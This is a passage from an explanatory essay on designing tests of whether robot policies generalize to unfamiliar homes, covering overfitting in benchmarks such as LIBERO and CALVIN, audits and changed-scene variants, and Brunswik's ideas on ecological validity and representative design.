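# How to design tests of robot generalization to unfamiliar real-world environments

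## What a generalization test for robots has to show

A generalization test for a robot measures whether a skill the robot learned in some places carries over to places it has never been. A robot that stacks dishes reliably in the laboratory may fail in the next building, where the counter is higher, the light falls from another side and the dishes have a different shape. The problem was small while robots stayed in factories and warehouses. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which announces a model for household robots, points out that a robot can do well with only weak generalization if it never leaves one building and handles known objects in known positions. Weak generalization is not enough for homes, shops and hospitals because they differ too much from one another.

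### How a robot learns a task

Embodied AI means AI systems that perceive and act through a real or simulated body. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts navigation, household assistance, driving, flying and manipulation (handling objects, usually with arms and grippers) among the branches of embodied AI.

A generalization test examines the robot's policy, the trained model that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into actions. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), describes a loop. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller converts the action into motor commands, and the sensors measure what has changed.

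Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, an account of a later Physical Intelligence model, set out the usual recipe. Engineers start from a model already trained on images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Each recording holds camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, the commands the robot carried out and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". Most recordings are demonstrations, in which a person typically steers the robot through the task by remote control. Training adjusts the policy π to maximize the average, over all the recordings, of

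log π(next commands | recent observations, instruction).

The formula rewards the policy for giving a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did next in the recorded situations. It does not measure whether the policy would succeed in a different kitchen, which only a test can establish.

The same test can evaluate both VLAs and general-purpose AI models, since it depends only on what the robot does. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared robot policies at 124 sites and included general-purpose models that controlled the robots. On the same tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 11 and 12 percentage points more task progress than the VLAs they ran against, while Grok 4.7 averaged about 7 points less.

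A trial, which many papers call a "rollout" or "episode", is one attempt at one task from one starting arrangement. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. Many researchers also report a progress score, the share of a task's steps or criteria that the robot achieved in a trial. The two measures can differ widely. When Nguyen and colleagues had a robot arm close a laptop, one policy brought the lid almost shut in 24 of 25 trials but closed it completely in seven.

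### Four situations called generalization

Roboticists have not agreed on what "generalization" means. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale et al., 2025) calls its measurement "the Wild West of modern robotics", because each group chooses its own kinds of novelty and measures them in its own setting. Most published tests put the robot in one of four situations, which make very different demands.

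The mildest test repeats a training scene. For one track of *RoboColosseum*, researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each task at the test site with the same robot, then ran the trials there, varying little more than the objects' positions. A test like this shows whether the policy has learned the task at all. Physical Intelligence notes that even showpiece demonstrations of VLA generalization, such as following new commands, typically take place in or very near the training environment.

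The next test uses a new arrangement in a known scene, where the room, camera and objects stay the same but the objects start in different places. How far they move matters a good deal. *H-VLA* (2026) moved objects to varied positions across the robot's reachable workspace. *GuidedVLA* (2026) shifted them by at most about two centimetres, within the range the training data covered, and reported the result as "positional" generalization. A test with shifts that small is closer to a repeat than to a new arrangement.

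A third group of tests changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed. *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) changes one of the objects' appearance, the background, the objects' shape or the starting layout, and keeps the camera and the robot's base in place. For example, it replaces a cup and some LEGO bricks with others of the same shape in different colours. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues made this approach systematic. They sort changes by whether they alter what the camera shows, what the instruction means or what movement the task requires, and divide these further into 22 kinds. Starting from the base task "put carrot on plate", a tester can change the tablecloth, reword the instruction or use a carrot of another size. Their two case studies covered 14 of the kinds in more than 1,600 trials. With enough trials, testers can attribute a fall in the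 success rate to the single change they made, but they don't learn how the robot performs when many factors change together.

At a wholly new site, counter height, lighting, clutter, drawer handles and floor normally all differ at once, in combinations the testers did not choose. The company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model at such sites in September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that had supplied no training data, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials. A version without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour did so in 9%.

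Figure called its test zero-shot, meaning the robot got no further training for it. The term is clear only if the writer says what was new, because the site, the objects and the task can each be new or old. Figure's robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, but the homes were new, and so were the toys, towels and bedding, which the company checked against its task-specific training data, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* on the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻. *RDT2* (2026) tested a new robot, scene, object and instruction all at once. It ran 256 trials per task but used only three environments, so the result covers many objects but very few places.

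Whether a test situation is new therefore depends on the training data as much as on the room. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare a test task with the most relevant training tasks, one kind of change at a time. In the strict sense, an environment is unfamiliar if the training data included nothing from it and nobody adjusted the policy to it. Developers can usually check this for a room in their records. Other kinds of novelty are harder to establish, and Ai and colleagues admit that the breadth of their data makes it difficult to quantify how novel their test instructions are.

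### What a success rate describes

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues define a task as the combination of an instruction, a rule for deciding success, and a distribution of starting states, meaning the situations in which a trial may begin and how often each occurs. A success rate is an average over that distribution. The instruction "clear the counter" therefore defines a different task, with a different success rate, when it applies to one kitchen than when it applies to any kitchen in the city, and trials of one task do not estimate the success rate on the other.

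The simulated experiment in *HomeLoop* (2026) gives some idea of how large the difference can be. An agent built on the language model Gemma did household jobs in a main house and then in ten others. If it had done as well in the other homes as in the main house, it would have passed 60.3% of 174 combinations of home and task, but it passed 42.0%. Of the 11 tasks it had completed in the main house, it failed nine in at least one other home. It also made new kinds of error, such as switching off the stove while a resident was cooking, which it did in seven of eight homes but never in the main run. A scripted agent had completed all 174 combinations, so none was impossible. Gemma attempted each combination only once, so chance must account for some of the changes, but 40 successes became failures and only eight failures became successes.

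Results from physical robots suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Nguyen and colleagues ran two tracks. In the first, policies trained on demonstrations from the test site, and the best one on a Franka arm, a common research robot, completed 84% of its trials. In the second, evaluators made up tasks on the spot in offices, homes, factories and food courts, and no system exceeded 13% in any category of task. Systems in the second track had not practiced the tasks or trained in those places, and the tasks differed from those in the first track, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar rooms. It does show that the 84% figure would be of little use to someone who wanted to use the robot elsewhere.

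### How a small difference becomes a failure

An image classifier that mislabels one photograph receives the next photograph unchanged. A robot's action, right or wrong, alters what its cameras record next.

Suppose a counter is three centimetres higher than any in the demonstrations. The gripper comes down slightly late, clips a mug and tips it over. The demonstrations contain few such scenes because practised human operators seldom knock mugs over, so the policy has to choose its next movement from an image unlike those it learned from. This makes another error more likely. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses the usual name for this process, compounding errors. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates it with an expert's path and a learner's path that start at the same point and drift apart a little at each step,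 until the learner is somewhere the expert never went.

Even without this drift, long tasks amplify a drop in the success rate of each step. If a counter holds eight items and the robot puts each away correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it clears the whole counter in 66% of trials (0.95⁸). If an unfamiliar kitchen lowers the rate for each item to 85%, the whole-counter rate drops to 27%. Compounding errors would lower it further.

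Other effects help the policy. It can react to disturbances, and Physical Intelligence reports that π0.5 can cope with people interfering while it works, though it does not always succeed on the first try. Developers can also use a method called DAgger, in which they let the policy run, ask an expert for the right action in each awkward state it reaches, and train on the answers. But these corrections come only from the places where the developers ran the policy. It is hard to predict from a policy's record in old kitchens how the helpful and harmful effects will balance out in a particular new one. A failed trial alone also does not show what went wrong. Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out that when a gripper closes without securing a cup, the robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen a poor grasp or moved too late.

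### Control against variety

According to Nguyen and colleagues, a physical test needs enough control for meaningful comparison and enough variety to learn about places beyond one setup. Increasing either tends to reduce the other.

Results can be compared only if the test conditions are controlled. If one policy clears a tidy counter and another fails on a cluttered one, the counters alone may explain the difference. The traditional remedy is to standardize the scene, but *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) observes that standardized tests usually cover a handful of tasks in a few scenes. Copying a scene to a second laboratory is hard because layouts and lighting are difficult to reproduce, and even robots of the same model differ slightly. Developers also come to fit their policies to a fixed scene.

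Real homes provide plenty of variety, but each one adds uncontrolled differences and takes time to reach and set up. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) adds scale as a third consideration, noting that simulation is cheap and perfectly repeatable but often models the contact between robot and object poorly, while tests on real hardware tend to be small and hard to reproduce. Psychologists faced a version of this conflict between control and variety in the 1940s, when Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people.

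*π0.5* (2025) compared versions of its model in mock rooms, for control, and then tested the model in three real homes, with ten trials per task. It found the mock rooms representative of the real ones. That is encouraging, but three homes are weak evidence about homes in general. Atreya and colleagues instead ran two policies one after the other in the same scene, and let the scene change freely between pairs of runs.

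### The kitchen example

Suppose a team wants to claim that its robot clears kitchen counters in homes it has never entered. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on demonstrations from other homes, and the team won't change it during the test. The team can run 400 trials, each of which is one attempt to clear one counter from one starting arrangement.

The claim concerns wholly new sites, so the team can't establish it by rearranging mugs or changing the tablecloth in its own test kitchen. The task itself is familiar from training. The objects will mostly be new too if the robot has to clear whatever the residents own, but they may not be if the team brings its own crockery.

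Four hundred trials is a modest number. Atreya and colleagues drew on 4,284, and Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 comparisons of two trials each, with up to 30 full-time operators. Still, many of the π0.5 household tasks took two to five minutes, and at that rate the team's 400 trials would require between 13 and 33 hours of robot motion, not counting the time to reset the scene and travel between houses.

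If the team ran all 400 trials in a single kitchen, it could estimate the success rate there to within about five percentage points either way, but it would learn nothing about how much kitchens differ. One trial in each of 400 homes would cover a wide range of kitchens, but the team could not tell whether a failure was due to a difficult kitchen or bad luck. Recruiting that many homes would also hardly be practical. With 30 homes, the number that Figure rented, the team could run 13 trials in each. If it also wants to compare its policy with a rival under matched conditions, each comparison takes two trials, so each home allows six comparisons.

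## How familiar test scenes inflate scores

Suppose the team with the counter-clearing robot works in one test kitchen for six months. Every week the engineers watch the failures, change something and keep the changes that raise the score. Without anyone cheating, they end up with a robot that suits that kitchen, and its score overstates how well it would do in other people's homes. Fitting a policy to the particular scenes of a test in this way is called environment overfitting.

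### Origin in reinforcement learning

The term "evaluation overfitting" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that researchers often judged a learning algorithm by its score on one simulated problem. A popular choice was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Designers could run the simulator as often as they liked while choosing the algorithm's settings, so they learned about the test before the algorithm was scored on it. At the extreme, a designer could submit a program with the best solution already written into it, and it would beat every program that had to learn.

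In data overfitting, a more familiar problem, a model fits the examples it learned from but does badly on new examples from the same source. Researchers detect it by testing on data held back from training. Held-back data from the same environment can't reveal environment overfitting, however, because the designer has tuned for that environment as a whole. Whiteson and colleagues were concerned with the learning algorithm and its settings, but with today's robots the same concern extends to the trained policy.

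A robot that will only work at one factory bench should fit that bench as closely as possible. Whiteson and colleagues call specialization overfitting only when the design suits the test at the expense of the target population, meaning all the environments and tasks the testers want to make claims about.

Whiteson and colleagues proposed drawing a new environment for every trial from a specified distribution. In one competition, programs had to hold a simulated helicopter still without being given the wind speed beforehand. If the organizers publish the distribution, designers can still tune for it, which is harmful when the distribution only roughly matches the real target. Keeping it secret and releasing a few practice environments protects better against such tuning, but a neutral party has to run the test and keep the distribution secret. Whiteson and colleagues thought this was practical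 mainly for one-off events such as competitions.

The advice spread slowly. In 2018, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* noted that the most common benchmarks still encouraged people to train and test on the same environments. The paper introduced CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels, so that researchers could train agents on one set of levels and test them on another. Its agents overfitted to their training levels to what the paper calls a surprising extent.

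### LIBERO and CALVIN

Most of the evidence about robot arms comes from two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and CALVIN. LIBERO has four suites, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, with ten tabletop tasks each. Its creators wanted to study how a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next, but roboticists now use it as a general measure of skill. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

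LIBERO's tests are nearly identical to its training tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the instruction, the objects, the surroundings and the rule for success all stay the same. Only the objects' starting positions change, by amounts too small to notice by eye.

In CALVIN, the robot receives a chain of five instructions, and its score is the average number it completes per chain over 1,000 chains. In the most popular version, developers train the robot in three table scenes and test it in a fourth. Jiang and colleagues found that the blocks on the table always start in the same poses in the published test, although during training they can start anywhere within a certain range.

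### A high score without language

Jiang and colleagues audited both benchmarks and three others. They first tested whether a model that plainly lacked general skill could still get a high score. They built a deliberately limited model, called a probe, from a ready-made image encoder and a small network that turned the encoder's output into movements. The probe had 90 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and no large-scale training on robot data.

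The model also could not read instructions. LIBERO draws its instructions from a fixed public list, so the researchers gave each task a number, and the model learned a separate internal code for each one. The code specified which of ten routines to carry out but contained no information about what the words meant.

This probe completed 99.0% of trials on Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. OpenVLA, a well-known VLA with seven billion parameters, had published scores of 84.7%, 88.4%, 79.2% and 53.7%. The best published result was more than a percentage point ahead of the probe only on Long.

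These figures slightly overstate the probe's performance. The researchers saved several versions during training and reported whichever scored best on the test itself, because LIBERO has no separate set of trials for choosing among them. The last version saved averaged 95.1% over the four suites, compared with 97.6% for the best ones. The conclusion still holds, and any other team could select versions the same way without breaking LIBERO's rules.

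On the version of CALVIN with a new table scene, the probe completed an average of 3.24 out of five tasks. That beat the widely used RoboFlamingo policy (2.48) but fell well short of the record (4.78). The probe did far worse on two benchmarks with more varied scenes. It scored 18.8% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, where the best score was 79.2%. On RoboTwin 2.0, which uses two arms, it scored about 60%, against a best of 96%.

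Task difficulty probably accounts for much of these gaps. Jiang and colleagues link them to the greater variety of objects and scenes, but in their own results the probe scored nearly the same in RoboTwin's plain scenes (60.4%) as in its cluttered, randomly lit ones (59.4%).

The probe's success does not show that other high scorers are incapable. Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that people can pass by memorizing the answer key. Some people who pass are good drivers, but an examiner can't identify them from the pass alone.

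### Memorized items or narrow conditions

A robot policy can score well on a benchmark by memorizing the test cases, or by learning to handle only the narrow range of conditions they come from. New test cases from the same range would reveal the first problem, but revealing the second requires conditions outside that range. Jiang and colleagues ran two checks on three CALVIN policies. They drew new test chains from the official generator, and separately they kept the official chains but placed the blocks at random within the range used in training.

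| Policy | Official test | Fresh chains | Blocks anywhere in training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 4.18 | 3.14 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 2.30 | 1.87 |

New five-task chains made almost no difference. Moving the blocks reduced X-VLA's average by a full task per chain, and the share of chains it finished fell from 71% to 46%. On LIBERO, redrawing the starting positions from the same generator as before changed no score by as much as a percentage point, over 10,000 trials for each of three policies.

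Fresh items did not lower the policies' scores, so memorization of individual test items cannot explain much of the high scores. The block results suggest that narrow test conditions inflated the scores instead. Every new pose lay within the range that training covered, yet all three policies did clearly worse on the new poses than on the few poses in the official test.

The experiment does not establish why the policies do better on the official poses. Developers may have tuned their models on the official test, as Whiteson and colleagues feared, or those poses may happen to be easy. In both cases, the published score overstates performance over the training range. Jiang and colleagues also observe that later policies lost more in absolute terms, but the losses were 25%, 23% and 21% of the original scores, so they are only weak evidence that newer policies overfit more.

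LIBERO's demonstrations show each task 50 times in almost the same layout, so testing with new object positions drawn from the training range would reveal little. To learn how a robot handles larger changes in position, a tester has to place objects outside that range.

### What happens when the objects move

Zhou and colleagues' LIBERO-PRO changes one part of the LIBERO tests at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO mostly failed when objects were swapped or the task changed. The paper's abstract overstates the drop by giving the new figure as 0.0%. OpenVLA and another VLA, π0, did fall to zero when objects were moved, but π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of trials on the Goal suite.

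A policy told to put the salad dressing in a basket reached for a can of alphabet soup that stood in the dressing's place. When no object was there, it grasped at the air. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", it picked up the dressing as usual.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of change: object layout, camera position, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. The benchmark has 10,030 tasks. In the first experiments, OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary trials and 92.4% of trials with a new background. Its success rate fell to 59.7% when the camera was moved and to 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose.

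Rewording the instruction did fairly little harm, but worryingly, this was because OpenVLA-OFT made little use of the words. On the Object suite, it succeeded about as often with a blank instruction as with the real one. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero because it usually went for the original object.

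Scores on both benchmarks have since risen considerably. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports the best result in the table among models not trained on LIBERO-Plus's changed scenes. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites the higher figure for π0.5. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) describe a small VLA from their own company that scores higher than the other VLAs on LIBERO-PRO.

| Test | First results | Late 2026 |
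|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, no training on changed scenes | 69.6% (OpenVLA-OFT) | 82.5% (MachEmbodied-U0) |
| LIBERO-Plus, any training | 79.5% (OpenVLA-OFT with extra data) | 85.7% (π0.5) |
| LIBERO-PRO, all changes | 53% (π0.5) | 73% (RageVLA) |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects swapped | 21% (π0.5) | 60% (RageVLA) |

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, came close to a perfect score on the LIBERO family of tests, including LIBERO-PRO, after studying the available training material and writing itself notes and code. The study also found that these notes helped less as tasks differed more from the demonstrations, and that success on physical robots still depended heavily on the task. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a language-model system that writes a separate program for each task completed 95% of the changed tasks on the Object suite and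 45% on the Goal suite.

Higher scores on the changed scenes can also come from fitting the test. VLANeXt's developers tried many designs and kept the one that did best on LIBERO-Plus, where it scored 83.9%. *Is Success All You Need?* counts this as a strength of the model, but it is also the kind of tuning that Whiteson and colleagues warned about. A test that the developers had never used would give a more trustworthy estimate of VLANeXt's robustness.

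### How to read a fall in the score

Jiang and colleagues object that LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus change the scene in ways the original training never covered, so a lower score may reflect weak generalization rather than overfitting. If every demonstration shows the milk to the right of the basket, a policy may fail with the milk on the left because it never learned to handle that placement.

The objection is sound, and it means the designs test different things. Fresh items from the same generator show whether a policy has memorized the test. A redraw within the training range shows whether the score holds across the conditions the policy should have learned. Changes beyond that range, as in LIBERO-PRO, show whether the skill extends to new conditions, which is closest to what the owner of a kitchen new to the robot wants to know. The limited probe checks the benchmark, not any particular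 policy.

The difference matters most to developers, because it determines what they need to fix. They need a broader test if a policy has overfitted, but if it generalizes poorly, there is good evidence that more varied training can help. Fei and colleagues gave a version of OpenVLA-OFT more than 20,000 extra recordings from changed scenes, and its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, though success with a different starting pose for the arm rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Singh and Kanjilal trained RageVLA on 132,610 recordings in which nearly every object was in a new position.

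The same test can therefore fall outside one policy's training range and inside another's. Swapped objects were new to π0.5, which had trained on the original LIBERO layouts, but not to RageVLA, which had trained on random arrangements. This makes a LIBERO-PRO score hard to interpret without a description of the training data. Another part of the audit by Jiang and colleagues showed that similarity between training and test data can raise a score on its own.

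Zhou and colleagues went further, concluding from their results that the policies had learned movements by rote. The evidence for this is mixed. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, success fell almost to zero, which suggests that the policies were not simply replaying fixed movements regardless of what the cameras showed. But a black image is so unusual that it might make any policy fail. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor from the LIBERO-PRO group, describes similar failures but acknowledges that they "do not by themselves establish memorization".

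Singh and Kanjilal tested for rote movement more directly, using RageVLA, a policy that works from a list of detected objects and their positions. They shuffled the positions in the list but left the camera images unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy must have been acting on the positions it was given. Few VLAs keep such a list, so the test is hard to apply to other models.

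### Faults in the changed tests

Changing a benchmark can introduce new errors, and Singh and Kanjilal document several in LIBERO-PRO. Its software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. With the usual set-up, a policy can receive the old instruction while the scoring program checks for the new goal. In a re-evaluation that someone posted in an online issue thread, π0.5 completed 4% of the changed tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the right one. The published leaderboard doesn't show which instruction each policy received, so this software fault may have caused some of the reported collapse on changed tasks.

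The evidence for a collapse on moved objects is stronger, because the original instruction is still correct in those trials. Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 themselves on the Object suite. It completed all 200 ordinary trials and 19.5% of those with swapped objects. They then moved the target object by set distances along one side of the table. π0.5 succeeded in 91% of trials at 7 centimetres, 60% at 14, 11% at 28 and none at 35. A test that moved objects by only a couple of centimetres would have missed nearly all of this drop. At 35 centimetres, however, the object was out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks, so no policy could have completed them.

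LIBERO-PRO's overall score can also mislead. OpenVLA scores 52% overall but fails every trial in which objects trade places or the task changes. Its successes come from other kinds of change, which leave the layout and the task the same, so repeating the old movement still works. Reporting a separate score for each kind of change avoids this problem.

According to *ELMO* (2026), instructions in LIBERO-Plus can contain leftovers from the file name, such as a code for the camera position, even when the test is not about language. A policy might then fail because of the strange text, and the tester would attribute the failure to the camera position.

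Newer versions of LIBERO deal with some of these weaknesses. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reviewed all 1,648 of its changed tasks six times to make sure a robot could do them. It also added changes that happen while the robot is moving, such as an object shifting partway through a trial. These mid-trial changes lowered the scores of 17 policies by an average of 26.5 percentage points and altered their ranking. FastWAM beat π0.5 on the ordinary tasks (97.8% to 93.3%) but lost to it under mid-trial changes (70.1% to 73.8%).

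In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 22 kinds of change at three strengths and compared each changed trial with an unchanged one that used the same task and random seed. The success rates of seven policies fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Two of the policies failed almost every trial when the instruction contained distracting extra text, but did much better with other changes to the wording.

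Jiang and colleagues still recommend the original benchmarks for everyday development, such as finding bugs or comparing a model with last week's version. If a model's LIBERO score drops from 95% to 60% overnight, the developer is alerted to a likely problem, regardless of how well the score predicts performance in real kitchens.

### Checks to run before the real test

The counter-clearing team can adapt these methods to its own test kitchen before it visits any homes.

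Engineers can first train a small policy on the same demonstrations as the full model, with camera images but no instructions, and run it on the same tasks. They should decide in advance which saved version to test, so that they don't pick a lucky one. If the small policy does nearly as well as the full model, a good score in that test scene is not evidence that the full model understands language or benefits from its size. A kitchen test with the single instruction "clear the counter" will almost certainly have this weakness, because a robot can ignore the words without lowering its score.

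The next check is to test the robot on new arrangements within the training range. The team goes through its demonstrations and notes where the mugs and plates stood, how many there were and which way they faced. It then draws new arrangements at random from those ranges and alternates them with its usual test arrangements. If the robot succeeds clearly less often on the new ones, the usual ones are too narrow or too easy. A person can steer the robot through a sample of the new arrangements by remote control to check that the task is possible in them.

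For the instruction check, the scene stays the same and the right action changes. With the same objects on the counter, the robot might hear "clear the counter" in one trial and "put away only the mugs" in the next. The scoring rule has to change to match the instruction. Given what happened with LIBERO-PRO, the engineers should also check the exact text that reaches the policy. Rewording the instruction without changing the right action is not enough, because a policy that ignores language will still pass. Jiang and colleagues reversed an instruction in SimplerEnv, a simulated copy of real robot set-ups, asking for the yellow block on the green one instead of green on yellow. One weaker policy, CogACT, fell from 60 successes in 288 trials to 28, while the two strongest showed no clear change.

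A few trials with a blank instruction are also useful. If the robot clears the counter anyway, the sight of a cluttered counter is enough to trigger the behavior, and in a real kitchen the robot might clear away food that someone meant to leave out.

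## What psychology learned about tests and real life

The counter-clearing team's test kitchen can pass all of these checks and still be a poor predictor of how the robot will perform in other people's kitchens. Psychologists have a similar difficulty, because they test people in laboratories but want to know how people behave elsewhere. They usually discuss it in terms of "ecological validity", which now loosely means how well a test's results hold in real life. Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term in the 1940s, meant something narrower.

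### Brunswik's original meaning

Brunswik studied how people judge things their senses don't register directly, such as distance. The eye receives a flat image, so the viewer has to infer how far away an object is from cues like its height in the image. No single cue is fully reliable. Brunswik used the term "ecological validity" for the correlation between a cue and the fact it signals, across the situations a person normally meets.

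*Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) reports early measurements by Stanford Seidner, who picked random spots in photographs from a popular magazine and estimated how far away each had been. Height in the picture correlated about 0.6 with real distance, and brightness about 0.2. The number of items lying between two objects correlated about 0.4 with the difference in their distances. These figures are rough because Seidner had only 75 instances from 12 pictures for each cue and had to reconstruct the distances from the pictures themselves.

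Brunswik's lens model places cues between a fact and a person's judgment of it, like rays passing through a lens. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains the model's three correlations. Ecological validity is the correlation between the fact and a cue, cue utilization is the correlation between the cue and the judgment, and achievement is the correlation between the fact and the judgment.

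If a viewer estimates distance only from height in the picture, and the estimate rises in exact proportion to that height, the utilization of the cue is 1 and the viewer's achievement equals the cue's validity, about 0.6. A viewer who used only brightness would achieve about 0.2. A viewer who combined the cues sensibly could do better than 0.6, as long as the other cues added information that height did not supply.

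In this sense, ecological validity is a property of the surroundings, so calling an experiment ecologically valid makes no sense. But an experimenter can distort the validity of cues. Holleman and colleagues recall Brunswik's objection to maze experiments in which rats always found food behind a black door and never behind a white one. Door colour predicted food perfectly in the maze, while most cues outside it are right only some of the time.

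The simulated robot benchmark LIBERO has much the same fault. An object's position almost perfectly predicts which object it is. This helps explain why a policy reached for soup that was placed where the salad dressing used to be.

### Sampling people but not situations

Brunswik separately proposed a way to design experiments, which he called representative design. The experimenter first decides which situations the results should apply to, then samples those situations, much as a pollster samples voters. Schmuckler (2026), in *Ecological Validity*, notes that later writers have often confused this proposal with what Brunswik meant by ecological validity.

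The proposal came from a complaint that psychologists chose their sample of people carefully but took hardly any care over their sample of situations. Brunswik's examples come from studies of whether people can judge intelligence from a face. One study had 63 judges but only 12 photographs, and another had 274 judges for 12 children. In the most extreme case, a crowd tried and failed to tell a railroad president from a criminal when both were seated on a stage. A researcher named Laird, who knew of the episode from a newspaper report, cited it in 1925 as proof that appearance is no guide to intelligence or personality, even though the crowd, whatever its size, had judged only two faces.

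Adding judges to a study gives a better estimate of how other judges would respond to the same faces, but it hardly improves the estimate of how anyone would respond to new faces. Brunswik therefore calculated two standard errors for one of his own studies, in which 25 people rated photographs of 46 students and he measured the correlation between ratings of different traits. The standard error was 0.04 for generalizing to new judges and 0.09 for generalizing to new faces, although he had more faces than judges. The two figures are for slightly different versions of the correlation. He thought sampling situations might matter more than sampling people, because people are probably more alike than situations are.

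In a study published in 1944, Brunswik tried the method on size perception. An assistant stopped a student at intervals during her ordinary day, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. They collected 174 situations, and Brunswik analysed 93 of them. The largest object was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest. On a logarithmic scale, the student's estimates correlated about 0.99 with the true sizes.

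Brunswik acknowledged that the figure was so high partly because the sizes varied so widely, and some individual estimates were wrong by a factor of three or four. The study also tested only one student, though the assistant's own estimates were similar. Hoffrage and Hertwig quote Brunswik's admission that the sample might "not be perfectly representative of 'life'", but he was sure it was more representative than any laboratory design. The study also took what he called an almost inordinate amount of working time.

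### Separate factors or natural combinations

Brunswik contrasted representative design with systematic design, in which the experimenter chooses the factors and their values. One of his examples is a study of rats pulling strings. The researchers chose five factors, such as the length of the string and the time since the last feeding, and gave each factor three levels. They tested one rat on each of the 243 possible combinations (3⁵). Every level of one factor occurred equally often with every level of the others, so the factors were uncorrelated, and hunger could not explain any difference in how the rats behaved with long strings.

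Factors outside the laboratory are usually correlated. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Chest pain and shortness of breath most likely mean a heart attack in an 85-year-old patient but a panic attack in a 20-year-old. A test that varies age and symptoms independently includes equal numbers of young and old patients with these symptoms, so its average score reflects a mix of patients that no clinic sees.

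A systematic experiment can show that something happens under the chosen conditions, and often what causes it. Brunswik compared this with meeting a wife who is taller than her husband, which proves that such couples exist but not that they are common. He also thought systematic experiments were useful for ruling out trivial explanations. They are much worse at showing how much each of several competing factors matters in daily life, because the result depends on how widely the experimenter varied each one.

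The vertical illusion shows how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. In certain textbook drawings, nearly everyone judges a vertical line to be longer than a horizontal line of the same length. Brunswik looked for the effect in his survey of the student's day, which included 25 vertical and 57 horizontal extents. He found a slight tendency in the opposite direction, though he had too few verticals to be sure. The illusion may therefore play little part in how people see rooms and streets.

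Representative design also has drawbacks. Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson favour natural conditions for brain research in *Keep it real* (2020), but acknowledge that factors sampled from life tend to be correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. Representative samples also contain too few rare events for researchers to learn much about them. If only one kitchen in fifty has a glass counter, a test in 30 representative homes will probably include none, so a team concerned about glass has to seek it out.

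Most changed-scene tests for robots, such as LIBERO-Plus, use systematic design. Running a robot in 30 homes as they are is closer to representative design, provided nobody picked the homes for convenience.

### The quarrel over everyday memory

Ulric Neisser, a founder of cognitive psychology, brought the issue to a wide audience. In 1976 he warned that an experiment's artificial situation can differ from everyday life in crucial ways and so produce irrelevant results. Two years later, in the opening address at a conference on practical aspects of memory, he argued that psychologists had hardly studied what was interesting or socially important about memory (Association for Psychological Science, *Remembering the Father of Cognitive Psychology*). He wanted to know, for instance, why people forget appointments and why they can find their way around their home town after 30 years away.

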